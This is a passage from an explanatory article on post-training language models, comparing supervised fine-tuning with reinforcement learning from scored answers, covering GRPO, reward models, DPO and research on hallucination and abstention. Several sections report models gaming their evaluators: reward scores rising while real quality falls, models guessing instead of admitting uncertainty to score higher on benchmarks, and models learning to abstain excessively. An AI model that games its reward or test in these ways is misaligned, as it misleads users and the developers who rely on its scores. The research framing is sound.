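# Training language models by scoring their own answers: what it saves over demonstrations, and what it leaves unsolved

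## Two ways to teach a model: copying answers and scoring them

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the text so far, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the network to make these predictions on a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The result, called a base model, continues documents well but is bad at answering requests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since a list of questions is a plausible document.

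A base model needs further training, called post-training, to become one that answers questions. Developers can train it to reproduce example answers, or they can let it write its own answers and have an evaluator score them. They use both methods for most current models.

### Copying: supervised fine-tuning

An example answer, written by a person or by a stronger model, is a demonstration. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict each token of the demonstration from the prompt and the tokens before it. For a prompt *x* and a demonstration *y* of *T* tokens, training minimises the log-loss

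$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ is the network's weights and π_θ is the policy, the usual name for the model being trained when it is treated as a rule that assigns probabilities to the next token. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so the tokens in the demonstration that the model gave the lowest probability influence training most.

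SFT uses the same loss as pretraining on web text, but with different data and a few different settings. Developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to answer questions, not write them, and they usually set the learning rate ten to a hundred times lower than in pretraining.

The loss measures only the probability the model assigns to the demonstrator's text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that it does not distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless one, such as a different synonym. It also rewards the model for imitating poor demonstrations along with good ones. During training the model always continues the demonstrator's text, but in use it must continue its own, a mismatch called exposure bias.

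### Scoring: one round of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned higher rewards. For a language model, one round works as follows.

1. The training program draws a prompt from a collection. The prompt needs no example answer.
2. The current model writes several answers to it, each one a rollout. The sampling is random, so the answers differ.
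3. An evaluator gives each finished answer a number.
4. The program converts each number into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the answer did than the model's typical answer to that prompt.
5. An update to the weights makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. The next round starts from the updated model.

Rollouts from the current version of the model are on-policy data; text from any other source is off-policy. The update in step 5 has a simple core. For an answer *y* with advantage *A*, the weights move in the direction

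$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where the gradient term is the direction that makes *y* more likely. SFT takes the same step with *A* fixed at 1 and with *y* supplied by somebody else. So the two methods differ in who writes the text and in whether the weight on it can vary, and in particular whether it can turn negative. A demonstration can only tell the model what to do more of.

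Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard choice in early work, trains an additional network to predict the expected score. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped that network to save memory and compared each answer with the others in its group instead. They called the method group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *DAPO* (2025), which builds on it, writes the advantage of answer *i* in a group with scores *r*₁ to *r*_G as

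$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only one is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The update pushes the model strongly towards the right answer and weakly away from each wrong one. If three answers had been right and one wrong, each right answer would get +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73.

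If all four answers score the same, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that prompt and the computing spent on the answers is wasted. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens most on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for the current model, and when its answers have become similar. For the same reason, *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) treats variety among the sampled answers as a condition for learning.

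Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges the advantage of a rare success. With scores of 1 and 0, a lone success among sixteen answers gets an advantage of +3.87, more than twice what it gets among four. Some researchers remove the division because it gives more weight to prompts on which the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. Lambert observes that removing it has a drawback, since a rare success on a hard problem may be exactly what the model should learn from.

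The score belongs to the whole answer, so in the basic form of GRPO every token receives the same advantage, including those in a faulty step that preceded a correct result. Both PPO and GRPO limit how far one batch can move the model. Once an update has raised a well-scored token's probability by more than, say, 20% from what it was when the model wrote it, the algorithm stops trying to raise it further.

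### What can serve as the evaluator

The loop asks only for a number, and developers have four main ways of getting one.

A labeller needs the prompt, the answers and instructions about what to value. Labellers usually compare two answers to the same prompt instead of grading each one separately. They mark a preference, often on a five-point or eight-point scale that developers later reduce to a choice between the two. Lambert stresses in *Preference Data* that the preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the other. People are too slow to score every answer during training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, judged direct human scoring prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

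They trained a stand-in for the person, a reward model. For language, developers typically make one by giving a language model a small new output layer that produces a single number *r*(*x*, *y*) for a prompt and an answer. To fit that number to human choices they use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and works much as chess ratings do:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

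The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers the first answer. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, because only the gap between scores matters. Training minimises −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_c) − *r*(*x*, *y*_r)) over the collected comparisons, where *y*_c is the answer the labeller chose and *y*_r the one the labeller rejected. To correct for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. People sometimes make mistakes even when one option is plainly better, and the formula alone gives such mistakes almost no probability.

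A reward model therefore needs a set of comparisons before training starts, and after that only a prompt and an answer. Lambert reports that the comparisons help most when their answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, since models differ in how they write.

An AI judge is a language model that reads a prompt, one or more answers and a set of written instructions, and returns a verdict. It can work without new human comparisons, but someone has to spell out the criteria. A rubric lists the criteria for a particular prompt. Lambert reprints one for a prompt that asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Its ten items include hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) and looser principles such as clear organisation. Developers commonly have another language model draft the rubrics, in some cases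 from a reference answer.

A programmatic checker is code that applies a fixed test to a model's answer. It needs a task whose answers code can test and something to test them against. If the prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, the checker extracts the final number from the answer and compares it with 77. If the prompt asks for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, the checker runs the function and confirms that the tenth is 55. A pass usually scores 1 and a failure 0, though some set-ups give credit for the share of tests passed. No such test exists for an explanation of opportunity cost, so a person or a model has to judge how clear and complete it is.

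### The objective: a high score, close to home

Left to maximise the score alone, training can carry the model a long way from where it began. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for distance:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the expected score of the model's own answers, averaged over the training prompts. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, usually the one that came out of SFT. The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from that of the copy. To calculate it, each answer's probability under the trained model is divided by its probability under the copy, and the natural logarithm of this ratio is averaged over answers the trained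 model writes. If the trained model is ten times more likely than the copy to write a certain answer, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers that answer's score by 0.23. A larger β keeps the model closer to the copy.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. A reward model's scores are less reliable on unfamiliar answers, and they can keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

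In best-of-n sampling, the model writes *n* answers, an evaluator scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The model's weights never change, which makes the method a convenient baseline for judging what reinforcement learning adds.

A related technique, rejection sampling, combines the two methods. It scores the model's own answers, often 10 to 30 or more per prompt, and fine-tunes the model on the best ones as if they were demonstrations.

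### A short history

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used simulated robots and Atari games to try to teach behaviour that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate. Contractors compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, and people saw less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons. Labellers preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned from demonstrations alone. Part of this advantage came from the feedback models writing longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length accounted for about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised learning.

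Two years later OpenAI applied the same sequence of demonstrations, reward model and reinforcement learning to general instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues reported that labellers preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3, a base model of the same size, 85% of the time. This preference reflects the combined effect of the whole sequence, since GPT-3 had received neither demonstrations nor scoring of this kind. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT with nearly the same method.

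From late 2024 the emphasis moved to tasks that a program can check. The first prominent successes were OpenAI's o1 and R1, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained a preliminary version, R1-Zero, with no SFT at all. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), its rewards came only from rules that checked the answer and its format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek used demonstrations again for R1 itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a pipeline that starts from a few thousand examples and then alternates between reinforcement learning and SFT. Recipes from 2026 still use both methods. For example, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra begins with general SFT, trains separate specialists with more SFT and extensive reinforcement learning, and merges them into one model.

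### Three views

Developers still use both methods, but there are three competing views of what scoring contributes. Advocates of scoring argue that it improves on demonstrations because nobody has to write the answers and the model trains on its own text instead of other people's. Defenders of demonstrations argue that good ones, carefully chosen or drawn from a stronger model, work as well with a much simpler training setup. Critics of the evaluator argue that training favours whatever earns a high score, deserved or not, so the model's quality depends on how hard the evaluator is to fool.

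## The case for scoring the model's own answers

Advocates of scoring rely on four premises. Recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. Training a model on its own answers exposes it to the kind of text it will produce in use. The model can learn from its failures, which demonstrations leave out. And the skill of its demonstrators does not limit what it can learn. Evidence against one premise does not weaken the others.

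### Four premises

The generation-verification gap is the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one. A standard example from computer science is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. A program can easily check a proposed trip by following it and ticking off the points, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds such a trip in every large network.

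Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a related result for base models. They mix valid statements and random errors half and half, and use the model's own probabilities as a judge. The judge passes a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The share of errors in what the model writes then satisfies

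$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err_judge is the share of the mixture that the judge gets wrong, |*V*| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which is usually small after pretraining. When possible errors far outnumber valid statements, a model that misjudges 10% of the mixture must write errors at least about 20% of the time. The theorem covers only this kind of judge. It does not show whether a labeller finds a legal brief easier to assess than to write, which depends on the task.

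In an essay on why language models need reinforcement learning, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) points out that models learn quite reliably from demonstrations to recognize whether two texts mean the same thing, or whether one contains facts missing from the other. A developer who has reference answers can therefore let the model write its own answers and use a model trained on such comparisons to score them against the references.

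Training on the model's own text is meant to address exposure bias, since in reinforcement learning the model continues its own answers, including their wrong turns. The argument comes from robotics, which has a mathematical bound on how errors compound when a robot copies demonstrations. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that the argument applies directly to language models. A robot that drifts off course can steer back, but a language model can only append tokens, so practice on its own mistakes helps it recover only if it has some way to backtrack. Models that reason at length before answering can backtrack by writing that a step was wrong and trying another.

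Goldberg uses a result from learning theory to support learning from failure. Suppose a teacher illustrates a set of numbers with 2, 4, 8 and 16. The set could be the even numbers or the powers of two, and if a careless teacher never shows 6, the learner can't tell which. A learner who can ask "is 6 in the set?" can find out, as long as the teacher answers truthfully. Demonstrations likewise limit a model to what the demonstrator chose to show, whereas scoring the model's own answers gives it feedback much like the teacher's reply. Goldberg finds a more popular argument less convincing. He accepts that SFT penalises a model for wording a correct answer differently from the demonstrator, but notes that SFT works very well in practice anyway.

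SFT can only pull the model towards what the demonstrators wrote, while an evaluator can prefer an answer that none of them could have written. The usual example is Stiennon and colleagues, whose labellers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written references. Levine, in *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, makes a broader version of the point. The failures of language models, from lapses of common sense to offensive replies, can be read as a sign that they need more scale, or that predicting text is not quite the problem people want solved. For scoring to help, the evaluator has to recognise the better answer, and the model has to write one occasionally, since it learns nothing from a group of equally bad answers.

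### Copying answers the model does not know

The best-known argument for scoring concerns facts. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made it in a 2023 talk, and Goldberg's essay restates and extends it. According to the news site The Decoder, Schulman described a pretrained model as holding a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that retrieves answers from that graph.

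Suppose the demonstrations include the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model already learned that fact in pretraining, the demonstration only trains it to answer correctly from what it knows. Now suppose they include a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the answer, "Solo", was never in the pretraining text. The demonstration is correct, but the model can't derive the answer from what it knows, so it learns to produce a plausible title without knowing the right one.

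In the second case, Goldberg argues, the model may just memorise the pair, which is harmless but of little use because developers want behaviour that extends to new questions. If it does generalise from the pair, it learns to make things up. In his words, "supervised training teaches the model to lie". He limits the claim to questions that draw on stored knowledge. It does not apply to creative writing, or to summarising or translating a text in the prompt, which contains the facts the model needs.

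Whoever writes the demonstrations does not know which facts the model knows. A correct answer to a question the model can't answer teaches it to make up facts, and an "I don't know" in reply to a question it can answer teaches it to withhold what it knows. Demonstrations written by a stronger model have the same problem, because that model knows different facts. Schulman predicted that smaller models trained to copy ChatGPT's answers, as in the recipe behind the 2023 model Alpaca, would make up facts more often.

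Scoring avoids the problem because the trainer doesn't have to know what the model knows. A model that invents birthdays will be wrong about 364 times in 365. If wrong answers score badly, training makes the model less likely to invent answers and leaves it likely to answer from stored knowledge. Goldberg expects the model to end up relying on what it knows or abstaining.

He sees two obstacles to abstention. A model that never writes "I don't know" can never earn a reward for it, so he suggests starting with some SFT on such answers and continuing with reinforcement learning. The model may also learn to abstain too often. He proposes high scores for correct answers, fairly low ones for abstaining and strongly negative ones for errors, and warns that this is "not easy to get right". Schulman made the same division, with demonstrations teaching the model how to express uncertainty and reinforcement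 learning teaching it when to do so. He added that the reward models OpenAI was then using were poorly suited to teaching it when, because they predicted which of two answers was better but not by how much.

### Graders that give no credit for "I don't know"

The Schulman–Goldberg argument assumes that a wrong answer scores worse than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues reply that most graders score the two equally. Under the usual rule, a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer.

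Kalai and colleagues mainly criticize the benchmarks that developers use to compare and select models. They imagine a Model A that never invents answers and always signals uncertainty, and a Model B that is identical except that it guesses when unsure. Model B would score higher on nearly every leaderboard. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit under a rubric that could still rank a fluent but invented answer higher. Training also favors guessing whenever the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

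They also trace invention to an earlier stage of training than Goldberg does. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people, and a base model can't learn them reliably from a single mention. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the base model will invent at least about 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors. The model already invents facts before it is trained on any demonstrations, though SFT on unknown answers can make this worse.

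Their remedy is to announce a penalty. The prompt tells the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, because a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with probability *p* of being right expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when *p* > *t*. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 a penalty of 3 and 0.9 a penalty of 9.

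Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on four leading models of late 2025 with 4,326 short factual questions. They added a precaution in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. This reduced errors for all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer choosing by accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated a scoring rule equivalent to losing a point per error, the precaution raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, which is worse than if they had never answered.

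*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bears on both arguments. It compares the same models trained with SFT and with GRPO under two different rewards. The two-valued reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The three-valued reward differs only in giving 0 for abstaining. If a group consists of one abstention and one invented answer, the two-valued reward scores both −1, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. The three-valued reward scores them 0 and −1, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. Without access to documents, Llama-3.1-8B had the following averages over four question sets.

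| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" for questions the model failed | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Ordinary SFT had the effect Goldberg predicted. The model stopped abstaining, answered three quarters of the questions wrong, and got fewer right than before. Reinforcement learning with the two-valued reward had the effect Kalai and colleagues predicted. Accuracy rose, but the model stopped abstaining and made more errors. Only the three-valued reward reduced errors sharply while keeping accuracy almost unchanged. So scoring reduces invented answers only if the evaluator rates an error lower than an admission of ignorance.

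The result for relabelled demonstrations weakens Goldberg's claim that developers *must* use reinforcement learning. He assumed that nobody can tell what a model knows, but Wei and colleagues estimated it. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know". The resulting model abstained almost as often as the one trained with the three-valued reward, but on less suitable questions. It got 37% of the questions it attempted right, against 60% for the other model. Demonstrations can therefore teach a model to abstain, but in this test scoring was better at teaching it when to abstain, as Schulman had said. Relabelling also requires sampling the model's answers and checking them, as reinforcement learning does.

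Later work confirms that models can learn to abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" under fixed three-valued rewards. Early in training, most of the groups that influence abstention contain only errors and abstentions. In a group with three errors at −1 and one abstention at 0, the abstention gets an advantage of +1.73, as large as a lone correct answer gets in a group of four. Lowering the abstention reward to −0.9 leaves this advantage unchanged, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and the size of the gap cancels out. The model therefore learns to abstain before it has learned to answer, and its accuracy stalls or falls.

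The size of the reward does matter in groups that also contain a correct answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that adjusting it trades accuracy against errors, and that moderate values cut errors with little loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. SFT on abstentions beforehand, which Goldberg had suggested, helped when the developers applied it carefully. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) goes further and gives an open admission of uncertainty the same 1 point as a correct answer, while an error gets 0. A model could earn full marks under this rule by never answering. Qwen3-8B instead abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one set and 27.5% in another, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. The paper's explanation is that the smallest change in behaviour that earns a high reward is to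 keep the confident answers and give up the doubtful ones.

### A puzzle about information

The arguments so far assume that the evaluator supplies something the demonstrations lack. Swamy and colleagues ask where it could come from when the evaluator is a reward model fitted to a fixed set of human comparisons. The data-processing inequality states that processing data cannot add information about its source. The reward model therefore holds at most the information in the comparisons, and probably less. Sampling answers from the policy adds no human judgements either.

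Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a simpler method that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, but scores an answer by the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. Training raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. DPO samples no answers during training and makes one pass over the data, whereas the usual method needs two stages. If the information is the same, a separate reward model looks unnecessary.

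Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions it is. Suppose the reward models and the policies are equally expressive, in the sense that every available reward model equals log π for some available policy π, and the reverse. Fit a reward model *r* to the comparisons, and call the matching policy π̂. The second stage looks for the policy with the highest expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are, which stands in here for the KL penalty. The exact solution is

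$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

Substituting *r* = log π̂ makes the numerator π̂(*y* | *x*) and the denominator the sum of all the probabilities under π̂, which is 1. Reinforcement learning therefore returns π̂, the same policy that direct training on the comparisons would have found.

If a prompt has only two possible answers and labellers prefer the first 80% of the time, the reward model learns to score the first answer higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. Reinforcement learning turns that gap into odds of 4 to 1, so the policy gives the first answer 80% of the time. Direct training fits the policy's odds to the labellers' choices, which also gives 80%.

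A second theorem shows that, with the KL penalty restored, reinforcement learning coincides with DPO, provided the available policies include the ideal one. A third concerns a variant of SPIN, a method that treats each demonstration as the chosen answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. The variant's updates equal those of plain SFT on average, because pushing all of a model's own answers down by the same weight has no net effect when their probabilities must sum to 1. Any benefit from sampling the model's own answers must therefore come from scores that differ between answers.

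The condition of equal expressiveness is plausible, since developers commonly build the reward model from the same network as the policy. But the puzzle applies only to evaluators that developers fit once to a fixed data set. A program that runs unit tests on a new answer, or a person who reads it, supplies information that was not in any earlier data set.

### The summarisation experiments

In practice, two-stage training usually beats direct training. To find out why, Swamy and colleagues removed as many differences between the two as they could. They trained open Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data from Stiennon and colleagues. Policies and reward models started from the same SFT model and learned from the same set of about 93,000 comparisons.

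Both methods used DPO and differed only in their training data. Direct training applied DPO to the human comparisons. In the two-stage version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO treated the top and bottom summaries as the chosen and rejected answers. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 test posts, and the researchers repeated each run with three random seeds.

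The two-stage version won clearly with the same number of training steps. Running a two-stage round after DPO improved the policy further without new human data. To check that the summaries didn't merely appeal to GPT-4o, Swamy and colleagues also calculated the objective that both methods are supposed to optimise, and the extra round improved that as well. Since the theorem predicts a tie, at least one of its assumptions must fail in practice.

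Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations for the gap. One is that a model's own answers are more useful to train on. They object that this doesn't identify a mechanism, because the labels on those answers come from a reward model that learned from the same comparisons as DPO. Another is that direct training fails to keep the policy close to the reference policy. That probably contributes, but both methods in the experiment used the same regulariser and the difference remained. Other researchers had added an explicit KL penalty to DPO and closed only part of the gap.

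When Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts, the win rate barely moved. This counts against the explanation that extra samples, even redundant ones, help by making the optimisation easier. If that were so, adding more of them should have raised the win rate.

Another possible explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data, such as the human comparisons, which covered summaries from many different models. To test this, the researchers built a narrower data set using only the SFT model's summaries, labelled by GPT-4o. With this data, a two-stage round starting from the SFT model only matched direct training. But a round starting from the DPO policy still improved that policy, which this explanation does not predict.

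The fifth explanation, which the evidence supported, is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. The researchers compared standard reward models with policies whose log-probabilities served as scores. The standard reward models ranked unfamiliar answers more accurately and picked better summaries in best-of-n sampling. But they were also more accurate on familiar kinds of answers, which still needed explaining because both types of model had started from the same network and seen the same data.

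### Searching only among policies that suit a simple evaluator

In their own explanation, Swamy and colleagues return to the generation-verification gap, which they illustrate in a footnote with a maze. An evaluator can judge a path with one rule, that it must reach the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy needs the right direction at every junction to walk the maze. The rule takes far fewer examples to learn than the directions.

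They hypothesize that something similar holds for summaries. Neural networks tend to find simple functions when these fit the data, even if the network is large enough to represent complicated ones. The reward model therefore learns a fairly simple rule from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that is optimal for that rule. In effect, the whole procedure searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple evaluator, while direct training searches among all policies and needs more data to find a good one. The abstract of the conference version, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), describes the benefit as "requiring less data".

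This does not contradict the data-processing inequality, because the reward model adds no information about what people prefer. It narrows the range of policies that training has to search using the existing information. A further theorem shows that direct training would find the same policy if developers could restrict it to policies that are optimal for simple evaluators. Nobody knows a convenient way to impose that restriction except by training the evaluator first. DPO uses the policy as its own reward model, but this does not avoid the difficulty. The policy's probability for each token has to reflect everything that could follow it, so this reward model is as hard to learn as the policy itself.

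The researchers found evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them by varying the size of the reward model. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. They then tested the hypothesis on two tasks where judging an answer is no simpler than writing one, so the advantage of two-stage training should disappear.

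In one test the model wrote two-word summaries. A summary that short takes almost no planning, so writing one should be about as simple as judging one. GPT-4o supplied the example summaries and the preferences. A round of two-stage training improved on the DPO policy by at most about one percentage point.

The other test made judging harder by using ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many of its words also appear, in the same order, in a human-written reference. An evaluator that reproduces this score has to contain something like a table of the reference summaries, and anyone with such a table could copy the answer from it. The two-stage round brought no improvement on this test. A second pass of direct training raised the score slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

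Both results fit the hypothesis, and the other five explanations do not obviously predict them. But both are null results, and each has another possible cause. Two-word summaries from one model are probably very similar, so the reward model has little to rank. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to help, since the score depends on a reference text it isn't given. The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage will disappear once there are enough comparisons to determine the policy directly. When the researchers trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the data, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. They concluded that even the full set was far too small to show the effect, so this result is consistent with the hypothesis but does not test it.

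The experiments on one task are enough to show that two-stage training can win when data, starting model and algorithm are all equal, but they can't show how large the advantage is in other settings. Every experiment used Reddit posts, and the largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of current leading models. The policy generated its samples in a single batch before each round, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning keeps sampling as the model changes. The losing method also learned from human comparisons, not demonstrations, so the results apply to SFT only by analogy. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger advantage on tasks that need long-range planning, such as those of software agents, but leave testing this to others.

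Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, challenge one part of the explanation. They too find that a policy scoring answers by its own probabilities usually ranks them less accurately than a standard reward model, but they deny that this is because the policy must also learn to write good answers. A policy can rank correctly if training raises the probability of right answers by a constant factor. If the starting model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, a tenfold increase may be enough to rank that answer first, even though the model will still almost never write it.

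Razin and colleagues confirmed this on Hamiltonian cycles with a 1-billion-parameter model. After they trained the policy directly on pairs of valid and invalid cycles, its probabilities identified the valid one in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly better than the standard reward model's 98.0%, but it never generated a valid cycle itself. The researchers attribute the usual weakness of such policies as scorers to their dependence on exact wording. Raising the score of one answer may leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged or lower it. The standard reward models were more accurate on paraphrased and translated answers, but the policies did as well or better on unfamiliar subjects such as mathematics and code.

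If they are right, the better ranking by standard reward models is no longer evidence that judging is simpler than writing, though the two-word and ROUGE-L tests do not depend on that ranking. The experiment also shows that a model's ability to judge answers can differ greatly from its ability to write them. Reinforcement learning with a perfect checker would not obviously help that model either, because a policy that never writes a valid cycle never earns a reward.

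## The case for better demonstrations

Defenders of demonstrations accept that scoring works. They argue that in most comparisons the model trained on demonstrations had narrow or scarce data, and that much of scoring's advantage disappears with better data.

### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

They are answering the claim in the title of a 2025 study by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (RL is reinforcement learning). Chu and colleagues trained models on text and image tasks, then changed the rules or the appearance of the task. In one task, the card game General Points, the player combines four cards, using each once, into an expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt gave the new values. Models trained with SFT did well under the old values but often failed under the new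 ones. Models trained with reinforcement learning after SFT did better under the new values.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference with more realistic material. Models that learned mathematics through reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects, while models that learned it from demonstrations often got worse at tasks that need no reasoning.

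Both studies show SFT failing with particular demonstrations and training schedules. That leaves open whether the method or the data caused the failure.

### Instructions that never vary

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card-game experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. A Qwen model trained on demonstrations of single moves solved 98% of puzzles like those in its training data. It solved none when the researchers renamed the moves, so that the prompt listed 1 for up, 2 for down and so on.

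To find the cause, they built a test in which the prompt asks for numbers but the scoring program accepts only the original words. The model solved 93% of these puzzles, so it could still play Sokoban but was ignoring the instructions. Every training prompt had contained the same instructions, and the model could predict the demonstrations without using the instructions.

To fix this, Lin and colleagues varied the instructions. In each training example, they replaced the four move names with random words and listed those words in the prompt. Success under three unseen naming schemes rose from zero to between 84% and 92%, and success on the contradictory test fell to zero.

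Varied prompts did not help with harder puzzles. The model solved only 9% of puzzles with two boxes on a larger grid, down from 19% before. When the demonstrations had both varied prompts and worked reasoning before each move, it solved 40% of the hardest puzzles and won 89% of card games under the 11, 12 and 13 values. The same model trained with reinforcement learning solved 10% of the puzzles and won 80% of the card games.

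That comparison makes SFT look better than it should, because some of the reinforcement learning runs went badly. A Llama model solved only 43% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles after reinforcement learning, against 99% after the best SFT. Reinforcement learning still did better than SFT at card games with five cards, by 37% to 23%. The experiment convincingly explains why SFT failed when the rules changed, but it is weaker evidence about which method is better.

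### Training for longer on better solutions

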